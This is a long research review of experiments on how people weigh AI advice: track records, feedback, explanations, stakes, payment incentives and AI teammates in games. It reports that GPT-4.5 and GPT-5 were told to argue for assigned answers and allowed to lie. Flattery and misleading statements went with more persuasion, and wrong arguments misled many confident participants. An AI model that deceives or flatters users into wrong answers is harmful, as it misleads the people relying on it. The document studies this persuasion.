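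Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each again. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct". Conversations lasted just over a minute on average.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record on questions where the participant felt sure. Every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. An adviser with a perfect record disagreed on the two questions the participant had got wrong, and an adviser that was always wrong disagreed on the two the participant had got right. Participants who received outcome feedback therefore learned who had been right in each disagreement. The fifth conversation was the test. The adviser always argued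 against the participant's first answer, so anyone who ended up agreeing with the adviser had changed their mind.

### A bad record with and without feedback

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure, except that they never learned the answers. Students' average confidence on the test question was just over 20%. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer.

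| Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the advisers' records made a clear difference, even though every adviser argued for its recommendations. The gap between the best and worst advisers was 34 percentage points, whereas the strict either-or view predicts no gap. The adviser that was right half the time fell in between, but its results on this measure did not differ significantly from those of either of the others.

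Arguments from an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61% of people. That was significantly more than the roughly 40% who Jones and colleagues estimated would have switched by chance, given how unsure people felt.

Without feedback, the worst adviser did as well as the best. After four conversations with an adviser, participants had learned too little about its accuracy to change what they did next. Because they had never seen the worst adviser's record, this result is not evidence that they relied on its arguments instead of its record.

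In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, feedback raised acceptance of a fairly good AI. Here feedback lowered acceptance of a bad one, so people were responding to the content of the feedback and not just to receiving it.

### The same record with an argument and with a bare hint

The third experiment is the most direct test of the either-or view. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to eight groups. The groups differed in whether the adviser had been right on all or none of the first four questions, whether students received feedback, and whether they had a conversation or got a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons.

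This time, each person was tested on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

| | Switched after a good record | Switched after a bad record | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% | 8 |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% | 5 |
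| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% | 0.7 |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% | 1.2 |

The last column compares odds. After a good record, 67% of people switched, which is odds of about 2 to 1. After a bad record, the odds were about 1 to 4. The odds ratio is therefore about 8, where 1 would mean the record made no difference. Odds are useful here because few people followed a hint at all, so the gap in percentage points could not have been large.

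When people received feedback, the record mattered at least as much in conversation as with a hint. The odds ratios were 8 and 5, which were not significantly different, and the gaps were 46 and 19 points. A good record also moved people's confidence further towards the adviser's answer, by 37 points in conversation and 18 with hints, a difference that was only just significant. There was therefore no sign that arguments made the record matter less, but the evidence that they made it matter more was inconclusive.

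This counts strongly against the strict either-or view, which predicts an odds ratio of 1 in conversation. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between questions, the researchers estimate the ratio at about 12 (margin of error roughly 4 to 40). The milder version, on which reasons only weaken the effect of the record, is harder to rule out because, within the same margin of error, a conversation could have cut the record's odds ratio by as much as two-thirds.

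The results also support the persuasion view. Across all groups, 42% of people gave up a right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. Bansal and colleagues had found that arguments for wrong LSAT answers misled people, but their participants gave no first answer, whereas the participants in this study started out right and almost certain.

The simplest account is that the effects of the explanation and the track record add up. Among people who received feedback, the odds of switching were about 6 times higher with a conversation than with a hint when the adviser had a good record, and about 4 times higher when it had a bad one. A good argument therefore helped advisers with either record, but it helped those with a bad record less. The most dangerous combination was a good record and a persuasive case for a wrong answer, which misled two people in three.

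Those people had disagreed with the adviser twice on questions where they felt sure, and the adviser had been right both times. Confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Someone who noticed this pattern would have had good reason to defer, but the experiment was designed so that deferring would fail on the fifth question.

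### What a conversation contains besides reasons

Besides explaining its recommendations, the adviser could answer objections, refer back to earlier questions and try to build rapport, as it was instructed to. The gap between 42% and 17% is therefore the effect of the whole conversation, and a written explanation alone might have had a smaller effect.

Jones and colleagues sorted the contents of more than 3,500 conversations into categories, using a language model that they had checked against human coders. When a language model disagreed with a participant, flattery and misleading statements were associated with a higher chance of persuading them, and appeals to experts with a lower chance. Mathematical arguments and appeals to scientific principles did not reliably predict success. Flattery in the adviser's first message was associated with about two and a half times the odds of persuading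 someone. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so this could be partly because advisers flattered people who already seemed willing to agree.

People who said they disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade. Those with more training in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although they had started with more right answers. If people had been checking each step of the arguments, training should have made them harder to persuade.

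Several features of the experiments may have made people easier to persuade than they would be elsewhere. Little depended on right answers, which earned no money. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and few people consult an AI that someone has told to deceive them. These features probably affected how often people accepted advice more than they affected the comparison between good and bad records, because all the groups faced the same conditions.

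The records were also extreme. An adviser that is always right and one that is always wrong differ much more in accuracy than two AI systems a person might really choose between. With ordinary differences in accuracy, the record would have less effect, whether or not the adviser gave an argument.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 263 decision-makers were American adults recruited online. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant. The researchers told both kinds of adviser which answer to argue for. All the decision-makers received feedback, but none were told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. The adviser had been right on either all or half of the first four questions, and was equally likely to be right or wrong on the test question.

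A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may expect a machine to behave consistently, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. Or human advisers may have lost the benefit of their good records by explaining right answers badly. Even when they had to argue for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", and another that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who later learns that such an adviser was right may think the adviser was just lucky.

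Participants' ratings fit the second explanation. They thought human and AI advisers with perfect records had made about equally few mistakes, but on a seven-point scale they rated their willingness to follow the adviser in real life at 5.4 for the AI and 4.3 for the humans. About half the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were no more likely to accept its advice than the others, which is some evidence against the first explanation. However, this comparison measures how often people accepted advice, not how much the record mattered to them.

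If poor explanations did lead people to give the human advisers less credit for having been right, then the effect of an adviser's record would depend partly on its reasons, which none of the three views predicts. In the third experiment, a good record made people more willing to follow a hint, which suggests that giving no reasons does less damage than giving bad ones.

The comparison between people and AI is imperfect. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, and nearly half the participants who talked to it did so because the researchers could not find them a human partner in time. Leaving those participants out did not change the main results.

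### When true arguments persuade more than false ones

Jones and colleagues also checked whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. Across the conversations in which its record did not indicate whether it was right this time, it persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

Because these shares are so close together, Bayes' rule implies that a convincing argument is very weak evidence that the adviser is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

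The average advantage was small, but it varied widely with how sure people were of their first answer. The researchers estimate that true arguments had an advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of that difference came from people who were confident and right, who were much harder to talk out of their answer. People who were confident and wrong were almost as easy to correct as those who were less sure. So arguments helped people tell right advice from wrong mainly when they already knew a good deal, though most people don't ask for advice in that situation.

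People also seem to have needed the conversation to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the third experiment's early rounds, people without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones when they disagreed with it in conversation. With hints, they accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so the right answers were not simply more plausible in themselves.

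Across the four experiments, the AI advisers admitted defeat or changed sides in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but almost never when defending a right one. GPT-4.5 gave up in more than half of its attempts to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. When the researchers excluded every conversation in which an adviser gave up, the overall advantage of true arguments fell just short of significance, but the link with confidence became stronger. GPT-5 never gave up in the fourth experiment, and its advantage when arguing for the truth (78% against 63%) could have been due to chance. Human advisers had a clear advantage when arguing for the truth (65% against 33%). They did worst when defending a wrong answer they had rejected at the start.

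### Trust that starts high

GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any record. After it had given four right answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it gave right answers. They conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and that experience mostly lowers it.

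Earlier research on human advisers found a similar asymmetry. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) report in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Their starting point was much lower, though. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them other students' estimates. The average weight of advice was only 0.27, even though accurate answers earned a bonus. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. A conversation removes much of that imbalance, which may be why people in the third experiment followed arguments so much more often than hints.

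It seems that trust can sometimes be gained as well as lost. In the fourth experiment, the first-round figure of 83% is a poor baseline because it came mostly from cases where the AI was arguing for the right answer, while on the test question it was right only half the time. On a fairer comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%, although the evidence for this rise was weaker with a different baseline.

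The third experiment also suggests that a good record can make an adviser much more persuasive when people are sure of themselves. In conversation, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of those who had seen the results and 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, people felt so unsure that nearly everyone was persuaded, so a good record could add little.

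### Mistaken or deceitful

People who see that an adviser keeps getting things wrong may still not know why. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the adviser that was always wrong, they rated errors 5.7 out of 7 on average and instructions 5.9, so they found the two explanations about equally likely, although the adviser had in fact been instructed.

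Their uncertainty was reasonable after so few questions. An adviser that guesses on two-option questions has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row wrong, and an honest adviser could do even worse on questions chosen to mislead people. The chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so guessing would be a very poor explanation for that record.

People should ignore an adviser that guesses, but one that always picks the wrong one of two options is as useful as one that is always right, because they can choose the other option. A deceitful adviser doesn't have to lie every time, though. In the third experiment, the adviser with the perfect record misled people only on the last question, and they had little warning from either its record or its argument.

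### Judging an adviser without feedback

Jones and colleagues were surprised that people failed to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, because people had managed it in earlier studies. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people estimating historical dates gave good advice more weight than bad, even though they discounted both.

People can tell a lot about an adviser from the date it suggests. One that puts the signing of the US constitution in 1450 obviously knows little about it, while a guess of 1778 may remind the listener that it happened late in the 18th century. An adviser that gives a very wide range of dates also shows that it is unsure. A wrong answer to a two-option question gives no such clues, because it is the same whether the adviser is slightly confused or completely ignorant.

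People can also use their own confidence in place of feedback to judge an adviser. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) argue that someone who feels sure of an answer can treat an adviser's disagreement as evidence that the adviser is wrong. Disagreement should be weaker evidence when the person is unsure.

This works because agreement separates good advisers from bad ones best when the person is usually right. Suppose someone is right on 70% of all questions but on 90% of those where they feel sure. If errors are independent, an adviser that is right 80% of the time will agree with them more often than one that is right 60% of the time. The difference is 8 percentage points across all questions and 16 on those where they feel sure.

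In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with help from four computer-controlled advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and feedback did not significantly change this.

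The next two experiments showed a weakness in the method. In the second experiment, some advisers agreed with the participant more often than others who were equally accurate. Without feedback, people's ratings of the advisers' competence depended on how often the advisers agreed with them, not on accuracy, although accuracy still had a small effect on whose advice they used. Agreement increased an adviser's influence even among people who received feedback.

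The third experiment used three advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant felt sure, one agreed more when the participant felt unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on the participant's confidence. Without feedback, the adviser that shared people's confident opinions had the most influence, although its lead was statistically clear only over the third adviser. With feedback, it had the least influence. It was the least useful of the three because it mostly told people what they already believed.

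This method could not work in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Every participant had been confidently right on two of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other two. Every adviser agreed with the participant on exactly two of the four, so without feedback, good and bad advisers looked the same. Participants also had only four encounters from which to judge the adviser, while the people counting dots had about a hundred with each of theirs.

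The lack of usable clues seems to be enough to explain why people had trouble telling the two advisers apart. Jones and colleagues mention that the AI's skill at explaining away its mistakes could be responsible, but people who received only hints, which can't explain anything away, did no better.

People did learn something from the conversations. Without feedback, they resisted the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones in the early rounds, and in the second experiment they rated the adviser with the perfect record as wrong less often than the others. Yet they were just as likely to follow the bad adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

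## Why a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal cost a team different amounts

Most of the experiments so far treat all errors as equally harmful, but accepting wrong advice can be much worse than refusing right advice, or the reverse. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker who consults an AI about a patient. If she refuses right advice, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the usual care. If she accepts wrong advice, she may give the wrong dose.

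A second asymmetry is between the human and the AI. When they share a reward, an error by either lowers the team's score, but usually only the human can be hurt, fined or blamed. In a simulated search mission in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot advises a person whether to take the time to deploy an armoured robot before searching a site. The adviser and the person share the goal of finishing quickly and keeping the person safe, but only the person is in danger if the advice is wrong.

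### One payoff for every wrong answer

In the simplest case, every right final answer earns the team a reward γ and every wrong one brings a penalty β, whoever came up with the answer. Solving the task takes effort, which reduces the team's payoff by λ, while accepting the AI's answer takes none. P(AI) is the chance that the AI's answer is right, and P(human) is the chance that the person would get it right alone.

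value of accepting = P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β

value of solving = P(human) × γ − (1 − P(human)) × β − λ

Accepting is the better choice when the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

accept when P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derived this rule for a reward of 1, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) extended it to any reward. The rule for when checking is worthwhile, which explained the maze results, is the special case where checking always finds the right answer and a wrong answer carries no penalty.

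Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, the effort of solving the problem feels as bad as losing 2 cents, and the person is right 80% of the time. The person should accept the AI's answer if it is at least 70% likely to be right, because the saved effort makes up for the lower accuracy. If the reward and penalty both rise to a dollar, the threshold rises to 79%. As the stakes rise, saved effort matters less, and the choice depends mainly on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

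P(AI) is the chance that one particular answer from the AI is correct, so the AI's track record and its explanation are both evidence about it. The rule assumes that the person estimates this chance correctly, knows their own accuracy and chooses the option with the best expected outcome. The experiments on confidence and feedback show how often people fail to do this.

An AI's accuracy therefore matters only on the answers people accept. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues trained AIs to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On one artificial dataset, this cut a simple AI's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.59 to 0.65, because the AI became confident on more of the cases it got right. On the four real datasets, the team's actual payoff fell.

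Under this rule, the two errors cost almost the same. In the 10-cent example, a person who accepts a wrong answer when their own would have been right loses 10 cents instead of gaining 8, a difference of 18 cents. A person who refuses a right answer and then gets the question wrong loses 12 cents, counting the effort, instead of gaining 10, a difference of 22 cents. Raising the penalty for wrong answers adds the same amount to the cost of both errors, so it gives people a reason to be more careful but not to trust the AI's answers less than their own.

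### When one error does more harm

The threshold changes when the two errors have different consequences. If the person and the AI disagree about a question with two possible answers, and effort is negligible, the rule becomes:

accept when P(AI) > cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong refusal)

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal do equal harm, accepting an AI's advice is the better choice when the advice is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm, that threshold rises to 80%. A health worker who refuses advice she thinks is 70% likely to be right may therefore be making the best decision, even though an experimenter would usually count her refusal as under-reliance.

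The size of the difference depends on what happens after a refusal. If the usual care would miss a serious illness that the AI has spotted, refusing the AI's advice may harm the patient as badly as a wrong dose would. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* treats refusing correct advice as, at worst, a failure to gain anything from the AI, which is true compared with not having the AI at all.

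Which error is worse can also depend on what the AI recommends. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) simulated a case in which missing a disease was weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm.

| The AI's advice | A wrong acceptance means | A wrong refusal means | Accept if the AI is more likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill", against a doctor's "healthy" | False alarm (cost 1) | Missed disease (cost 3) | 25% |
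| "Healthy", against a doctor's "ill" | Missed disease (cost 3) | False alarm (cost 1) | 75% |

A doctor who uses the thresholds that follow from the rule above will accept many warnings that turn out to be wrong and refuse many reassurances that turn out to be right. Someone who counted only the errors would see the first as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance.

In the simulation, the unequal costs changed both which advice the expert accepted and which advice the AI should give. Wolczynski and colleagues also count the time an expert spends whenever the AI disagrees, so their AI withholds advice that is unlikely to be worth the interruption. In one simulated setting with equal error costs, an expert was right 83% of the time and a conventional AI 78%. Advice on every case made the expert's decisions worse, even when disagreements took no time. These results depend on how the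 researchers modelled the experts, so they can't show whether real doctors would adjust to unequal costs.

### Who bears the loss

The second asymmetry has had much less attention. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines human-AI teams by their shared goals, but notes that an AI cannot be fully responsible for a decision and treats the division of responsibility as an open research problem. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes the human as bearing full responsibility for decisions made with AI advice. No experiment appears to have changed who bears the loss while keeping the team's payoff the same.

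The closest evidence is a survey of business managers by Lior Gazit and colleagues, which Haduong and Smith cite. The pressure of responsibility seemed to override the managers' reasoning, so that they used AI advice less appropriately. But the survey asked managers what they would do and did not observe what they did.

The acceptance rule shows why such an experiment would be useful. In the 10-cent example, accepting benefits the team when the AI is at least 70% likely to be right. Suppose the person can also lose 20 cents of their own, through a fine or blame.

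| When the person loses an extra 20 cents | Lowest P(AI) at which accepting pays for the person |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| After any wrong answer | 75% |
| Only after accepting a wrong answer from the AI | 85% |
| Only after giving a wrong answer of their own | 50% |

Making a person bear more of the loss has little effect if they bear it after every wrong answer. It acts like higher stakes, and can never push the threshold for accepting advice above the person's own accuracy of 80%. It matters more whether the loss depends on whose answer it was. People have a reason to refuse advice that would help the team if they expect criticism for trusting a machine, and a reason to accept advice that would hurt the team if they can blame the machine. Without experiments, it isn't clear which is more common.

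### When to let a trivia AI buzz

In the trivia tournament, wrongly accepting an AI's answer and wrongly refusing one had different effects on a team's score, because a right answer to a tossup earned 10 points and a bonus question, while a wrong early answer lost 5 points and barred the team from answering again. A team deciding whether to mute an AI therefore had to compare the AI's accuracy with how its human players would have done.

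Let p be the AI's accuracy when it buzzes, q the chance that the humans would have answered correctly if it had stayed silent, and V the value of winning the question. Leaving the AI active is worth pV − 5(1 − p) on average, and muting it is worth qV. The team should therefore leave it active when:

p > (qV + 5) ÷ (V + 5)

V, the value of winning the question, is 10 points if only the question itself counts. Winning also gave a team the right to play the bonus, which was worth about another 24.5 points because teams answered 81.7% of bonus parts correctly. With the bonus included, V is about 34.5. Muted AIs still helped with bonuses, so muting did not change this value.

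| Chance that the humans would have been right | Accuracy the AI needs if V = 10 | Accuracy the AI needs if V = 34.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 73% | 65% |

A wrong answer from the AI loses the team 5 points, while staying silent loses nothing, so the AI has to be more accurate than the humans' chance of answering correctly. If the humans have a 40% chance, the AI has to be more accurate by 20 percentage points when only the tossup counts, but by about 8 when the bonus counts too. The more points the team can win, the less the penalty and any saved effort matter.

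Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the AI, but they left out bonuses. If the humans had a 40% chance of answering correctly, muting an AI that was right 55% of the time would gain points on the tossups but lose more in missed bonuses. Some of the mutings that look good in their analysis may therefore have lost the team points overall.

The AIs' buzzes were wrong 29.4% of the time and the humans' 20.0%. An AI with that error rate is still worth leaving active unless q, the share of the questions it buzzes on that the humans would have won without it, is above 56%, or 66% counting the bonus. The humans' lower error rate doesn't show that q was that high, because it covers only questions on which they chose to buzz, whereas q also counts those on which they would have stayed silent or buzzed too late. These AIs were probably better than the typical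 one in the pool, though, because teams had already muted some of the weaker ones.

The calculation leaves out humans' own wrong answers. If the humans would answer 40% of the questions correctly and lose 5 points on another 10%, muting is worth less, and the thresholds fall from 60% to 57% and from 48% to 46%. It also leaves out the other team, which can answer without competition after a wrong buzz and may win the bonus. Counting the other team's chances means a wrong buzz hurts the team more, which raises the thresholds by an amount that depends on how good the opponents are.

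In the bonus phase, a wrong answer lost no points, so teams should have given whichever answer was more likely to be right. If an AI is right 45% of the time and the humans 40%, the team should accept the AI's bonus answers when it has no other information, but it should mute the AI on tossups, even counting the value of the bonus. The team can make both choices without changing its opinion of the AI or reading any explanation.

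### Caution about unexplained action

Caution about letting an AI act may therefore reflect the stakes as well as the lack of an explanation. A team that could read the AI's reasons before every buzz would still have needed stronger evidence than in the bonus phase. The stakes may also help explain why people facing the moral dilemmas were much less willing to let an AI adviser act than to consult it, since they could ignore its advice but might be unable to undo its actions.

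*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) shows that the setting can change people's willingness to delegate even when the track record stays the same. Students in Germany played a businessperson choosing between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and human experts who succeeded 60% of the time. Each student saw one of six services. Three could have grave consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases), and three were less serious (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). For all six services, the student earned €4 if the service succeeded.

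Students chose the human experts more often when the consequences were more serious. None of the services came with an explanation, so the lack of one can't account for the difference between them. The algorithm would fail 10 fewer times in every 100 cases, and higher stakes should have made that more attractive, because 10 misread scans matter more than 10 bland meals. A success rate doesn't show how bad the failures are, and the students may have feared that a machine's would be worse, but nothing in the payments justified that fear.

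### Do people take more care when more is at stake?

Several experiments have raised how much people gain or lose from every answer, but none penalized a wrong acceptance more than a wrong refusal. Raising the stakes for every answer should mainly make people less inclined to accept advice just to save effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the payment in a maze experiment with 114 participants. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance on the AI. Showing the AI's route, which made its answer easier to check, reduced over-reliance by more than twice as much on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

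*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that stakes had the opposite effect. Its 52 participants looked at pictures of block-shaped creatures and diagnosed a made-up bone disease, first alone and later with an AI's advice. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 90%. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI advice but was no more accurate, and it over-relied on the AI more. On the strict measure, when the AI's advice was wrong, the typical participant kept a correct first diagnosis 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

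Money can't explain this, because the AI was right on 28 of the 40 cases (70%), so following it every time would have earned about £1 of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one. The AI had also been right on 70% of the practice cases, where participants could compare its answers with the correct ones.

With low stakes, people who took longer to decide were more likely to keep a right answer. With high stakes this link disappeared, but there is little sign that the extra time did harm. These estimates suggest a milder effect than Johnson's conclusion that under high stakes, people who deliberated longer deferred more to wrong advice. It's also uncertain how different the stakes felt to participants, because the typical participant in both groups gave the task the highest rating for importance.

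Haduong and Smith used the familiar task of spotting fake hotel reviews. In an early version of their paper, they analysed data from 85 people and concluded that pressure improved the use of AI advice, because people who stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake switched to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay. But the effect was tiny, and the two groups were right 49% and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

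The revised version, with 302 people, reversed the conclusion. Some participants gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 80 cents for each wrong one. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but overall they did not use it better. Payment pressure made people more likely to accept right advice when the AI highlighted influential words, but less likely to accept right advice or resist wrong advice when a language model wrote the explanation. A separate 30-second time limit lowered accuracy, and some participants said they had gone along with the AI.

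These results may conflict because the tasks differ. Anyone who traces a maze carefully can find the exit, so a larger reward leads to better answers by making people more careful. People judging hotel reviews were close to guessing however long they took, and the bone disease was hard to diagnose with confidence. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but that helps them choose which advice to accept only if the effort helps them work out which answer is right. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't verify their own judgement may hand the decision to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

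### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues varied people's incentive to make an effort, not the consequences of their mistakes. They point out that a fully informed and rational person will sometimes accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Whether this is a mistake depends on whose interests count. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read saves time by accepting the AI's verdicts, but the extra errors harm the patients.

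Their remedy is a bonus for right answers that people find themselves. In the 10-cent example, a 2.5-cent bonus would exactly offset the effort and raise the threshold for accepting from 70% to 80%, which is the person's own accuracy.

In a test of this idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and confidence, then accepted the answer or chose one of 16 labels themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the label themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but could get 6 more for choosing the label themselves on images where the AI's confidence was low.

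| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Right answers | Right answers on images that people judge better than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The targeted bonus seems to have helped most where people had an advantage over the AI. The paper reports all these differences as statistically significant, but its test statistics are more consistent with thousands of people per group than with 60. With groups of 60, the differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, and even the seven-point gain in the last column is uncertain.

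The fall in acceptance is also smaller than it looks, because people could choose to label the image themselves and then give the AI's answer. They did this 17.3% of the time without a bonus, 45.4% with a bonus on every image and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some must have reached the same answer independently, but others said they had done it for the money. This may be why people with a bonus on every image did slightly better than people without a bonus on images where the AI had the advantage, even though they officially accepted its answer on only 29.7% of those images, compared with 73.4%.

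## How people judge AI partners in games and missions with a shared outcome

In most of the experiments so far, the AI is an adviser that suggests an answer and leaves the decision to a person. An AI partner also does part of the work, so the outcome depends on both of them. People can see a partner's actions as well as its suggestions, but the team's score also depends on their own performance. They still respond to how a partner has performed. They also tend to trust partners that communicate, but often don't get better results with them.

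The outcome is often shared only in a loose sense, because many researchers pay participants the same amount whether the team succeeds or not.

### Working with a partner that may not do its share

In *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018) had 200 people play a game with computer agents in which both players had points at stake. The person and the agent had to transcribe a set number of words between them, and each chose how many to do without knowing the other's choice. Each player lost 1 point for every word they transcribed. If the pair reached the target, they split a reward of 1.75 points per word equally. If they fell short, they got no reward and still lost the points for the words they had transcribed. The agent gave no reasons and sent no messages, so people could judge it only by what it had contributed in earlier rounds.

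Under these payoffs, a person could gain by doing an extra word even when the agent would probably do its share. Suppose the target is 6 words and the person expects the agent to do either 3 or 2. Doing 3 words earns the person 2.25 points if the agent does 3, but loses 3 points if it does 2. Doing 4 words earns 1.25 points either way. The extra word earns more on average if the chance that the agent does only 2 is above 19%. With a target of 14 words, that threshold drops to 8%.

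Everyone played five rounds with one agent and then five with another. For some people, the first agent did at least half the work. For the others, it did less than half in at least one round. The second agent was the same for everyone. It did half the work in its first round, and after that it predicted how much the person would do and did the rest.

People who had played with the less helpful agent trusted the new one slightly less at first (4.11 out of 5, against 4.33). This difference faded, but their behaviour was affected for longer. In the final round they did 58% of the work, compared with 52% for people whose earlier partner had been reliable. They also did about twice as much unnecessary work over the game and earned 10.6 points, compared with 14.5 for the other group.

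People carried one AI's record over to another, which made them too cautious with a partner that deserved more trust. The new agent's behaviour may have prolonged this caution. It did only the work it expected the person to leave undone, so people who did extra work saw it do less.

More recent experiments have used language models as partners, though in different games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Each player kept their own earnings, so the payoff was not shared. When people could exchange messages with a chatbot, they cooperated with it at least as much as with a human. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against the chatbot, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever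 it did. People may have paid less attention to the chatbot's record, but the two strategies produce the same moves if a partner never betrays the player.

### When the score is a poor guide to the partner

A team's score is weak evidence about either member. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) studied people's preferences among AI teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two AI agents, drawn from a pool of eight. They earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score. They could see the agents' moves and hints but got no reasons for them.

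The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated the agent as a teammate. The correlation was 0.35, so the score accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings. Without an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20 and the score accounted for 4%.

People seem to have reacted more to particular moves. They could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable, though such moves were rare overall.

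People may still have considered the agents' records. Hanabi scores also depend on the luck of the draw and on how well the person plays, so it makes sense to judge a partner by its moves. But no single kind of move predicted the ratings well either. Siu and colleagues estimate that the rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each percentage point increase in how often an agent discards a card it knows it could play. However, the agents other than the random one differed by only about half a percentage point on this measure, and it correlated with the ratings no more strongly than the score did.

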